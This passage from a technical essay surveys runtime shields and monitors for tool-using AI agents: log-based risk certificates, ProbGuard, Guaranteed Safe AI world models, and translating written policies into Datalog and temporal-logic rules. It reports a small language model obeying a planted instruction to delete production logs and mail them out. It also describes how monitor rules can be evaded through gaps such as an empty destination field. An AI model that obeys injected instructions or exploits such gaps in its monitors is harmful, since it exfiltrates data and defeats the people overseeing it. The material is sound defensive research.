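Customers change too, partly in response to the agent. If somebody discovers a sentence that reliably gets a refund, other customers will soon use it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper arguing that AI systems should come with proofs of safety relative to a model of the world, gives a similar example from driving. If an autonomous car has driven a million miles safely, that is evidence about the next million, but the evidence may stop being valid if people get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

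### Estimating the responses from logs

A designer can estimate how often each response occurs instead of assuming the worst one at every step. Agents usually log their calls and the results, so the data may already exist. Ali Baheri and Peng Wei (October 2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, use such logs to bound the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task of at most $T$ calls.

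Their model is an MDP without rewards. Its states are the truth values of a few predicates, and its actions are types of tool call, which may include a class of argument such as "email to the current customer". One of the actions is HALT. They make four assumptions:

- **Markov:** given the current predicate values and the call, the rest of the transcript carries no further information about the next state, and the probabilities don't change over time.
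- **Irreversibility:** once the agent has reached an unsafe state, it stays there.
- **Safe stop:** HALT ends the task safely from any state that isn't already unsafe.
- **Independence from the agent:** the probabilities depend on the state and the call but not on which agent made the call.

The irreversibility assumption is little more than a definition of harm. The safe stop assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails in the shop if the agent stops after issuing a refund but before sending the confirmation email, and the human who takes over forgets to send it. The independence assumption is reasonable for software, since a file system deletes a file in the same way whoever asks, but it is doubtful for customers. Ana may react differently to a curt email than to a friendly one, and the model treats both as the same action.

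The Markov assumption is also more natural for software than for people. The agent's earlier tone doesn't affect how a file system responds, but Ana remembers the whole conversation. If the agent has already turned her down twice, her next message will probably differ from what she would have written at the start, even if every predicate has the same value.

Besides making these assumptions, the engineer has to list the candidate results of every call in every state, because the logs supply only their frequencies. For the mail server, the list might be "accepted" and "rejected". Baheri and Wei point out that leaving out a result that can happen breaks the guarantee, whereas adding one that can't happen is always safe and only loosens the bound.

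### From frequencies to a certificate

The frequencies in the logs are only estimates, so the method also needs a margin of error for each pair of state and call. This margin is harder to calculate because what the agent has seen affects which calls it makes next, so the number of times a pair appears in the logs depends on the results being counted. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample size $n_0$ for each pair before looking at the data, then use only the first $n_0$ results. If a pair has fewer than $n_0$ results, they allow any probabilities over its candidate results.

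For the other pairs, the true probabilities lie close to the observed frequencies. The distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences, so a distance of 0.1 means that 5 percentage points of probability have moved from some results to others. The allowed distance, or confidence radius, is

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_0}\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\delta}}$$

where $k$ is the number of candidate results, $R$ is the number of pairs in the model, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that any of the margins is wrong. A call with only one candidate result needs no margin.

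Suppose a call has two candidate results, one of them harmful, in a model with 96 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$. With 4,000 logged uses of the call, $\beta$ is about 0.064. Even if the harmful result never occurred in the logs, the upper bound on its probability would be 3.2%. Two such calls in one task could push the total bound past a risk budget of 5%. Permitting the call at each of 10 steps within that budget would take about 160,000 harmless uses. (These figures are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper.) A busy shop may have that many logged emails, but it won't have them for each combination of predicates.

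The bound itself comes from robust value iteration. Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $k$ more calls from state $s$. It equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. With no calls left, it is 0 in every other state. For larger $k$, the computer applies

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)}\ \max_{q \in C_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s')$$

where $D(s)$ is the set of calls the shield permits and $C_{s,a}$ is the set of probabilities within the confidence radius. The outer maximum picks the most dangerous permitted call. The inner one picks the most dangerous probabilities that the logs can't rule out, which it does by moving up to $\beta/2$ of the probability from the least risky results to the riskiest.

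Baheri and Wei prove that, under their assumptions and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the collection of the logs, $\bar V_T(s_0)$ is at least the true risk from the starting state $s_0$ for every agent behind the shield. This holds even if the agent uses the whole transcript, acts randomly or tries to do harm. The shop could therefore replace its language model, as companies do every few months, and keep the certificate, provided the tools, the permissions and the environment stay the same.

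The bound holds for all possible shields at once, so the same logs can be used to choose one. The algorithm starts by permitting every call in every state and removes permissions one at a time until the bound is within the budget. It gives priority to removing calls that a sensible agent would rarely use. Otherwise it would tend to keep the agent from leaving its starting point, since that is the easiest way to make it safe.

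### What the experiments found

Baheri and Wei built two test environments. In the first, the agent crosses a 7 by 7 grid between opposite corners, the 3 by 3 block in the middle is unsafe, and 16% of moves slip. The exact probabilities are known, so they could compare the certified risk with the true risk. Without a shield, the worst possible agent is almost certain to enter the block within 16 moves. For a shield built from 12,000 logged episodes, the method certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified limit. However, the shield forbade about half of the available moves. It would have forbidden a quarter if the method could use all the data instead of only the first $n_0$ observations.

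The other environment is a simulated file system. The task is to make an authorised change to a protected directory after getting confirmation, in at most 10 calls. The agent does harm if it gives itself access to the directory before the confirmation and then writes or deletes there, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent and contain no example of harm. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs, with a risk budget of 5%, and tested each against an adversarial agent.

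| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (Baheri and Wei) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |
| Plug-in: treats the logged frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certified only for the agent that made the logs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |

The plug-in shield certified zero risk but let the adversary do harm in all 200 repetitions. It estimated the ordinary calls well, but the harmful sequences never appear in the logs, so it gave them a probability of zero and did not block them. Baheri and Wei's shield treats anything on the candidate list as possible after a call nobody has tried, so it blocked those calls.

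They then tested the shield built from the scripted agent's logs, unchanged, on Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings. Including the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, which each ran 150 episodes. In about 30% of the episodes, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0 to 84.7% across controllers. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe, so each controller's true rate of unsafe episodes with the shield is below about 2%, at 95% confidence.

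The 7B model behaved well when it wasn't attacked, but without the shield it carried out the planted instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked all 39 attempted deletions, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without it. At the less random setting, the shield raised the 3B model's task completion from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the model went back and asked for confirmation when its premature attempt to gain access was blocked. At the same setting, the smallest model started with the forbidden call every time and never finished a task.

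The models tested were small ones from 2024, but that matters less than usual because the theorem covers the worst possible agent. A bigger limitation is that the models answered with only the name of a tool. They wrote no emails or commands, so there was no free text for the action types to leave out. The sandbox also contained no people. A certified risk that rounds to zero means the candidate lists leave almost no route to harm through the permitted calls. Baheri and Wei could write those lists with confidence because they had built the file system.

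### How much memory the certificate can tolerate

Baheri and Wei don't simply assert the Markov assumption. They also bound the cost of violating it. Suppose that two histories with the same predicate values can lead to different probabilities for the next state, but that the distance between them is never more than $\eta$. The true risk is then at most

$$\bar V_T(s_0) + \frac{T\eta}{2}.$$

The file-system task has $T = 10$ and a budget of 0.05, so the extra term is $5\eta$. Even if the certified risk is exactly zero, this term uses up the whole budget once $\eta$ reaches 0.01. The history may therefore shift the probability of any next result by at most half a percentage point.

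They tested the assumption on their logs by checking whether the next state still depended on the previous state once the current state and call were fixed. On the sandbox, none of the 15 pairs with enough data showed a significant dependence, and the largest distance measured was 0.084. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, they shuffled the histories at random, and the largest distance was below about 0.20 in 95% of the shuffles.

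So chance alone can produce distances twenty times the 0.01 allowed by the budget, and a real dependence of 0.01 or even 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. With the measured 0.084, the formula gives an extra risk of up to 42%, and with 0.20 it gives 100% (again, this arithmetic is not in the paper). More data would help, but measuring probabilities to within 0.01 takes about 160,000 observations, as computed above, for each pair and each kind of history.

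The sandbox certificate still has some value. The dependence can add at most $T\eta/2$, and rerunning the value iteration with $\eta$ added to every confidence radius can give a smaller figure. If the candidate lists leave no route to harm, shifting the probabilities makes no difference, but then the safety comes from the lists rather than the statistics.

The test can detect larger faults. When they removed the predicate that records confirmation, 4 of the 7 testable pairs failed. But the test looks back only one state. When they made it also account for the previous call, the chance level on the sandbox rose from 0.20 to 0.51, and no pair on the grid had enough data left to test. They acknowledge that the test can "refute a predicate set, never certify one".

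### Learning the agent and its surroundings together

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a model from logs in a simpler way. It also reduces each situation to a few predicates, but its model has no actions. The model is a Markov chain, a table of how often each state follows each other state, built by counting transitions in recorded runs. In a household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those times, so the chain gives that transition a probability of 17%. The plug-in shield treated everything unseen as impossible. ProbGuard avoids this by adding one imaginary observation to each transition that the designer considers possible.

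While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With GPT-4o-mini as a simulated household agent, 40.6% of runs were unsafe without ProbGuard. Stopping the agent whenever the probability fell below 0.9 reduced this to 2.6%, but also cut task completion from 59% to 10%. With warnings at the same threshold, 14% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 48% of its tasks, which seems a better trade-off for most households.

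Wang and colleagues also tried ProbGuard in a driving simulator. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned of a collision up to 38.7 seconds in advance, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run they tested. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave up to 15.8 seconds of warning, though for some violations it gave only a fraction of a second.

Because the chain has no actions, it mixes the agent's habits with the environment's responses. A state counts as dangerous if this agent tended to get into trouble from there in the recorded runs. If the household switched to a more careful agent, the chain would overestimate the danger, and if somebody planted malicious instructions, it would underestimate it. The chain also doesn't show which of the agent's options is dangerous. It is useful as an early warning, but the shield still needs its model of what each action can lead to.

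ProbGuard relies on a theorem that, with enough runs, the estimated probability of staying safe comes close to the true one. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per scenario, but they calculated that an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence requires 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks. They say they were testing usefulness, not certifying anything. They name the Markov assumption as the main threat to their results, because a coarse set of predicates may miss delayed effects, a problem that more runs cannot fix.

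### Could anyone build a good enough model?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a plan for environments much larger than a shop. It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model. A shield fits this pattern, with its abstraction as the world model. They grade world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no model, level 1 uses black-box simulators, level 2 uses machine-learned models that people can test, level 3 uses models that experts have fully audited, and level 4 uses models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world.

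They accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models by hand for systems that deal directly with human users or the economy, and they doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and proving that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This keeps the model understandable, but it also causes the voucher problem, because the agent can't send the email if the set includes everything Ana might do.

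Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson also argues that the designers of a model can't know what a person will do with a chatbot's answer. The person might post it, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should include.

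Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal methods, thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he would rather spend the time asking directly which harms are likely and what would prevent them.

Martinez Suñe, commenting on Dickson's essay, points out that the proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is about 90% for an error rate of 1% and 10 steps. This reasoning is sensible, but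 it requires knowing $\varepsilon$, and the sandbox test shows how hard such a number is to measure even for a toy file system.

Their broader defence is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to unstated beliefs, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would prove that accurate enough models are possible. This is less convincing, because an agent can get by with a rough idea of what will work, notice when something fails, and try again, whereas a proof needs to cover every outcome in advance.

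Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, it can rule out temperatures of 50 degrees or more without predicting the temperature. She would also add a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows and hands over to a cautious backup system if the two don't match. The monitor would supply the alarm that the tank's shield lacks when it reaches the paradise state. It would catch the extra inflow from a broken fitting, but not a voucher code that changes hands where the monitor can't observe it.

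In the comments under her post, Hatfield-Dodds calls "risible" the claim that anyone can build a model both sound and tight enough to be useful. He approves of the monitors but asks why anyone with a real guarantee would need them. Another commenter asks how one would build a sound model of human psychology. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the paper, defends the approach with the example of machines that make DNA. The machine would check each sequence against a list that a safety board had approved, so it wouldn't have to predict what the sequence does to a human body. This would work, but only by avoiding the modelling problem, and it would stop the machine from making anything new. The shop could do the same by letting its agent send only approved emails.

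In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark reports that the success rate of AI systems at proving that existing code meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. This makes verification much easier, but a proof that an action is safe according to a model of how software and people respond is not evidence that the model is accurate.

Learned models might help with that. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a symbolic one together, measure the error between them, and correct both as they go, and it cites earlier work that has done parts of this. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey drawing on 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe. The plug-in shield is a small example, since its predictions were good everywhere the logged agent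 had been but worthless where the adversary went.

The two sides disagree less about the shop's emails than the tone of the argument suggests. Ammann writes that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but works badly for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless large numbers average out the differences. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots either. The shop could use averages for its vouchers. If two codes in a thousand end up with the wrong person, it can work out what vouchers will cost it in a year and decide whether that is acceptable, but it still can't promise Ana that hers will be safe.

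## Translating written policies into formal rules

Companies write their rules as prose in staff manuals, and each sentence has to be translated into a formula before a shield can enforce it. MENTOR uses a language model to do this. None of the proofs described so far show that the translation is correct, so a shield can provably enforce a formula that doesn't match the rule in the manual.

The systems in this section are monitors, which check calls against the rules and the history but don't work out which actions could lead to a violation later. A shield also needs policies translated into formal rules, but a translation mistake can do more damage there because a shield works backward from violations to block the earlier actions that could lead to them. For example, if the translator gives the shop's confirmation email a deadline of one call instead of three, a shield may block every refund,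 whereas a monitor would allow the refund and report a violation only once the email was late.

### From a sentence in a car's policy to two tool calls

In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic describe a checker they built for a voice assistant that operates a car's windows, climate control and navigation. One policy rule requires the assistant to "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%" when it turns on the air conditioning.

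A language model first splits the policy into rules with one condition and one remedy each. The window sentence already has this form, but "authenticate customers before a refund and email them afterwards" would become two rules. The model then gives each rule one of seven types, such as prohibition, precondition or confirmation. The window rule is an "auto-action", which the assistant performs without being asked. The model also lists which of the assistant's actual tools trigger each rule. The tool that sets the air conditioning triggers the window rule.

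Next, "open more than 20%" has to become a question that a program can answer. The model names the tool that reads the window positions, a pattern that matches the reading for any single window, the comparison "greater than" and the number 20. For the remedy, it names the tool that closes a window and leaves a gap for the window's name. In LTL, with one time step per turn of the conversation, the rule for each window $w$ would be

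$$G\big((\text{on} \wedge \text{position}_w > 20) \rightarrow \text{close}_w\big).$$

Ordinary code then compares the remedy with the tool's declared arguments. The window tool accepts names such as DRIVER, PASSENGER and ALL, so a call to close FRONT would fail the check.

Suppose the driver's window is open 25%, the passenger's 100%, and the two rear windows 0% and 10%. The assistant proposes only to turn on the air conditioning. The program finds two windows open more than 20% and no call to close them in the proposal or the history. It returns the proposal with the two readings as evidence and two calls to add, one to close each window. Once the assistant adds them, the program calculates that both windows will be at 0% and approves the proposal. The program also accounts for windows that the proposal would open. If the assistant proposed to open every window to 50% and turn on the air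 conditioning, the program would require it to close them all.

This works because every part of the sentence corresponds to a sensor, a number or a motor in the car. If the model can't produce a remedy with valid arguments, the software drops the executable form and keeps the rule as advice, which a second language model may discard. Bouchekir and colleagues conclude that turning more of the policy into executable rules would make the assistant more consistent. How much of it can be converted depends on how much of the policy corresponds to things in the car, as the window rule does.

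### A clause without a sensor

Suppose the shop's manual also contains the clause "do not pressure the customer". It has one condition, and every message the agent sends triggers it. The formula is shorter than the one for the tank's valve:

$$G(\text{send} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{pressure}).$$

Software can turn a rule such as "never pressure a customer" into an automaton with one ordinary state and an error state, but no tool reports whether a message counts as pressure. "You have until Friday to return this" is useful information, but repeating it three times in ten minutes, each time followed by the offer of a voucher, is pressure. The formal rule therefore still depends on a yes-or-no judgment that somebody must make for every message.

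A designer could replace a written policy with rules a program can check, such as offering a voucher at most once per conversation and never using the words "last chance". These rules are exact, but they don't mean the same thing as the policy, and an agent can follow both while making a customer miserable.

The designer could also let a language model judge the predicate, and formal rule languages allow this. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE, whose rules are in Datalog, a logic language that came out of database research. A Datalog rule derives a new fact from known ones. The shop's authentication rule could be

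$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{Refund}(a),\ \neg\,\text{Authenticated},$$

which means that the monitor blocks call $a$ if $a$ is a refund and the customer hasn't authenticated. A rule can also call outside functions, including one that puts a question to a language model.

One example from Palumbo and colleagues is a personal assistant made up of several agents that work for Alex. His manager's agent asks whether he is free this week, and a rule forbids any reply that says why he is busy. The first draft mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. The language model called by the rule recognises these as reasons, so the monitor blocks the draft. The second draft lists only the times when Alex is free or busy. The rule's logic is exact, but it depends on the model's judgement, and Palumbo and colleagues note that a cleverly worded reason would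 breach Alex's privacy if the model missed it. They leave open how often this would happen under attack.

A clause that looks factual can also require judgement. In an airline test from the same paper, the rules allow cancellation only under listed conditions, such as having both insurance and a covered reason. A simulated customer who booked by accident tries to describe this as a change of plans. Checking whether a reason is on the list takes only a lookup, but somebody has to decide which reason the customer gave.

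### Four kinds of error

Even if every predicate is clear, a rule can be missing, wrong, ambiguous, or correct but too narrow.

Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail manuals of a customer-service benchmark into Datalog, with several dozen rules for each. Both manuals require the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but neither set of Datalog rules includes this requirement. The monitor therefore didn't enforce it, and agents made several calls at once in 34.0% of the airline turns in which they used tools with the monitor, compared with 34.5% without it.

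Sometimes a written policy omits a necessary rule, so even a faithful translation will lack it. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for "skills", packages of instructions and tools that companies publish for agents. One of NVIDIA's skills for running jobs on a cluster of processors set no limit on retries, and the agent observed in the study kept resubmitting jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged that this was a real cost concern.

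Li and colleagues also give an example of a wrong rule. A skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model that translated the restriction left out the word "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment. Somebody will probably complain about a rule that is too strict, but one that is too lax can go unnoticed until it causes harm.

People make mistakes in temporal logic too. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, call writing such formulas error-prone, slow and dependent on expertise. For example, the shop's refund rule might seem to be

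$$\neg\,\text{refund}\ \,U\ \,\text{authenticated}.$$

But $U$ requires the second event to happen eventually, so a customer who asks about a parcel and leaves without logging in would break this rule, although nobody has refunded anything. The correct formula also allows the case where no refund ever occurs. Omitting $G$ is another easy mistake. The formula $\text{refund} \rightarrow F\,\text{email}$ applies only to the first moment of the conversation, so it doesn't require an email after a refund in the tenth step.

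The window sentence is ambiguous. "Close all windows if they are open more than 20%" could mean that the assistant should close each window that is open that far, which gives the two calls above. It could also mean that the assistant should close every window if any of them is open that far, including the rear window at 10%. Or it could apply only if all the windows are open that far, in which case the assistant does nothing. Bouchekir and colleagues' translator chose the first meaning, which is surely the most sensible, but the grammar allows all three.

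The word "when" in that rule is also ambiguous. It could mean the moment the assistant turns on the air conditioning or the whole time it stays on. Under the published definition, a rule stays active for the rest of the conversation once triggered. Taken literally, this means that if the driver later asks for a rear window to be half open, the program will require the assistant to close it again, even though the same policy lets the assistant open a window beyond 25% with the air conditioning on if the driver confirms. The program would not require this for the driver's window, because the assistant has already made that closing call and the definition removes calls already made from what it requires.

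A formal rule can match the written policy word for word and still be too narrow. In another test, Palumbo and colleagues wanted to stop agents from sending data to addresses planted by attackers. Once an agent has read untrusted text, their rule requires every destination in an outgoing call to come from the user or another trusted source. But such a call passes if its destination field is empty, because there is no destination to check. They closed the gap with a second rule that blocks these calls when the field is empty.

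The airline rules also check less than a customer would expect. They require the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but they accept one from anywhere in the conversation, even if it was for a different reservation. The retail rules tie a confirmation carried over from earlier in the conversation to a specific order.

### Checking a translation

FORGE can accept rules translated by a language model, but Palumbo and colleagues state that such a translation "carries no formal guarantee". They propose a coverage check, which looks for at least one formal rule for each requirement in the manual and should reveal missing rules. They also propose a faithfulness check, which tests whether the text justifies each formal rule and should reveal wrong ones. A person or a language model has to perform both checks, because they compare prose with a formula. Neither check would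 have found the empty destination field, because the rule agreed with the sentence in that case.

Software can compare formal rules with one another to look for redundant rules and for contradictions, such as a call that one rule allows and another denies. Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days but never on sale items, and a customer returns a sale mug on day 10. The software can find the conflict, but only the shop knows which rule should take precedence. FORGE always applies the denial. According to Palumbo and colleagues, these analyses can miss redundancies and contradictions when rules refer to themselves, which Datalog rules often do to trace where data came from.

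Building a shield would add another check for contradictions. Suppose the manual requires the agent to answer every customer message with an email on its next call but forbids emails to customers who haven't authenticated. When an unauthenticated customer writes in, the agent must break one of the rules. The backward computation would classify the starting state as losing, so no shield would exist, whereas a monitor could run for months before the conflict appeared.

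Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call the rules deny never runs, provided that coverage is complete and the facts are accurate. A shield's proof needs the same conditions. Datalog also ensures that every check finishes and gives a single answer.

Datalog treats any statement it can't derive from the facts as false, so a missing record can be harmless or dangerous. If the record of a customer's login is missing, a refund rule that requires login blocks the refund. If no record shows that a document came from an untrusted source, a rule against leaks lets an email go out. A translator therefore has to decide, for each predicate, whether missing information should block the action or allow it.

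VIGIL prevents another mistake, which is writing rules about things that don't exist. It first extracts a list of actions, argument names and values from the record of the agent's run. The translator, Claude Opus 4.6, may use only this vocabulary. The translator usually fits each clause into one of six temporal forms, such as "never", "only after" or "followed within a fixed number of steps by". The shop's confirmation rule would fit the last form. Ordinary code then rejects any statement that uses other vocabulary, and the software reports clauses it can't express as unsupported.

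The clause "Do not pressure the customer" would presumably end up on the list of unsupported clauses, where it belongs. The shop would then know that the monitor isn't enforcing it and could assign it to somebody else. The danger is that the model instead uses a text pattern that looks close enough, such as "last chance".

A solver determines exactly whether the recorded run violates each accepted statement. But the calendar rule without "bulk" passed all of these checks, because calendar changes were part of the vocabulary. The checks establish that each term refers to something in the run, but not that the rule has the same meaning as the manual.

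Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit how often a translation into LTL is wrong. It needs $n$ sample sentences for which experts have written the correct formulas. The translator scores several candidate formulas for each sentence, perhaps by how often it produces each one when asked repeatedly. The designer sorts the scores of the $n$ correct formulas from lowest to highest and uses the score in position $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ as the cutoff, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. For a new sentence, the translator keeps every candidate that scores at least as high as the cutoff. If the new sentence comes from the same source as the samples, the kept candidates include the correct formula with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the translator keeps only one candidate, the software uses it. Otherwise, the software asks a person to choose.

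This method suits ambiguous sentences, since two plausible meanings should give two high-scoring formulas and so prompt a question to a person. It helps less with other errors. It can't find a rule that nobody wrote down, and if the experts' own formulas are too narrow, it counts narrow formulas as correct. The guarantee is also an average over sentences, so at $\alpha = 0.05$, a manual with 20 clauses could still contain one wrong formula on average. To be 95% sure of the whole manual, the designer would allow each clause an error rate of $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, and a cutoff then exists only if there are at least 399 sample sentences. Translating the 20 clauses by hand would take an expert less work than writing formulas for 399 samples.

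### How accurate are the translations?

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck for agent safety because only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations by language models had the correct meaning on one benchmark. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, since each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields.

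The *Planetarium* benchmark (2024) tests whether models can translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for automated planners. The problems come from three toy domains: stacking blocks, moving balls and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of its answers were correct. The 24.8% figure is poor evidence of how well a current model would translate a refund policy, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the benchmark doesn't cover usage policies. The gap between valid and correct answers is still a useful warning, because software can easily check whether a formula is valid, and most wrong answers passed that test.

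A newer result is much better. Aruta and colleagues had two experts write 1,100 sentences, many deliberately awkward or ambiguous, with their correct formulas in ATL\*, a logic that extends LTL with statements about what particular agents can bring about. Where a sentence had two valid meanings, such as "every agent can prevent a breach", the answer key listed both. On the sentences held back for testing, the best commercial model got 86% right after seeing a few examples, and a small open model trained on the rest of the data got 84%.

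Aruta and colleagues chose the language model Llama 3.3 70B as the grader because it agreed most closely with human experts. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable graders and often rejected correct formulas that differed in form from the experts' version. A team that uses its strongest model to check translations should therefore expect it to reject some correct ones.

Even 86% accuracy per sentence is low for translating a whole manual. If errors were independent, the chance of translating 20 clauses without a mistake would be $0.86^{20}$, or about 5%. A real manual might be easier to translate because its sentences are rarely so contorted, or harder because its clauses depend on one another and on tools.

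VIGIL gives indirect evidence from 152 recorded agent runs. It detected 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on 80 harmless runs. When the model that wrote VIGIL's rules judged whole runs directly, it found only 48 of the violations, with 5 false alarms. Having a model write rules for a solver seems to work better than having it judge whole runs, at least for rules about order and matching values. But Li and colleagues labelled the runs themselves and discarded cases where the specification was ambiguous or the record had too little information to decide, so the test leaves out the clauses that are hardest to translate.

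Other results measure whether agents finish their tasks. With FORGE's translated rules, the average success rate of three commercial models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The car assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, passed all three attempts on 16 of 30 hidden tasks, compared with 15 for the organisers' baseline. It passed at least one attempt on 24 tasks, compared with the baseline's 20, but used more than four times as many tokens. It did worst on tasks where it had to notice that a request was ambiguous, because code can check whether the assistant asked the driver a question but not whether it should have.

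A good task score doesn't show that the translation is complete, because the benchmark may not check the missing rule. In 1,368 retail runs without their monitor, Palumbo and colleagues found 17 in which the agent looked up products before the customer had authenticated, which the manual forbids. Thirteen of those 17 runs got full marks on the benchmark.

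## Hazard labels from a learned classifier and the guarantee that remains

Suppose the shop has translated its manual perfectly into formulas, one of which forbids any email that reveals another customer's details. Before each email is sent, the shield relies on a learned labeler to decide whether it would reveal such details. The labeler might be a small classifier trained on examples or a large language model with a prompt, and either will sometimes be wrong.

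Labels on the proposed call, such as "reveals another customer's details", determine whether the shield permits the call. Labels on the transcript, such as "the customer has proved who they are", determine which game state the shield is in. A wrong transcript label can affect every later call, while a wrong label on a proposed call affects only that call.

### What the proof covers now

Write $f_t$ for the true labels at step $t$, $\hat f_t$ for the labels that the labeler assigns, and $a_t$ for the agent's action. The shield receives only $\hat f_t$, so its theorem is that the sequence

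$$(\hat f_0, a_0), (\hat f_1, a_1), (\hat f_2, a_2), \dots$$

satisfies the specification. The shop cares about the same sequence with $f_t$ in place of $\hat f_t$. If the labeler marks an email containing Ana's address as harmless, the first sequence contains a harmless email and satisfies the rule, while Ben has Ana's address. The tank's stuck gauge had the same effect, and so does a robot's camera that fails to recognise an obstacle.

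A labeling error can also switch the shield off. Suppose the abstraction assumes that a customer who has proved their identity stays authenticated until the conversation ends. A language model that rereads the chat at every step might label the customer "authenticated" after the tenth message and "not authenticated" after the eleventh. The abstraction excludes that change, so the game moves to the paradise state, where the shield permits everything. A designer who uses learned labels should either allow such changes in the abstraction or stop the agent when the labels change in a way the abstraction excludes.

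### A guarantee that depends on the miss rate

A weaker guarantee is still possible if the designer can limit how often the labeler misses hazards. Assume that the formula, the environment model and all the other labels are right. A proposed call is hazardous if the shield would block it given the true labels. Let $\beta$ be an upper bound on the probability that the labeler marks any given hazardous call as safe, whatever has happened before it. Suppose also that the agent proposes at most $k$ hazardous calls during the task.

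Let $S_i$ be the event that the shield has stopped each of the first $i$ hazardous calls. Then

$$P(S_i) = P(S_{i-1})\,P(\text{the shield stops call } i \mid S_{i-1}) \ \ge\ P(S_{i-1})\,(1-\beta).$$

Before the first hazardous call nothing has gone wrong, so $P(S_0)=1$. Applying the inequality $k$ times gives $P(S_k) \ge (1-\beta)^k$, and therefore

$$P(\text{violation}) \ \le\ 1-(1-\beta)^k.$$

If the agent proposes fewer than $k$ hazardous calls, the missing ones count as stopped, so the bound still holds. For $\beta = 0.01$, the bound is 1% for one hazardous call, 9.6% for ten and about 63% for a hundred.

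The labeler's errors don't have to be independent, because $\beta$ holds after every possible history. If the designer knows only that each hazardous call, considered on its own, has a 1% chance of slipping through, it's possible that no two errors occur in the same task. The chance that at least one hazardous call slips through could then be as high as the sum $k\beta$, which reaches 100% at a hundred calls.

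Only hazardous proposals count towards $k$. A well-behaved agent could send 10,000 harmless emails with $k=0$, while an agent that has obeyed a planted instruction might attempt a hundred leaks in an afternoon. The water tank's proof held for any agent, but with a learned labeler the guarantee depends on $k$, and therefore on how the agent behaves.

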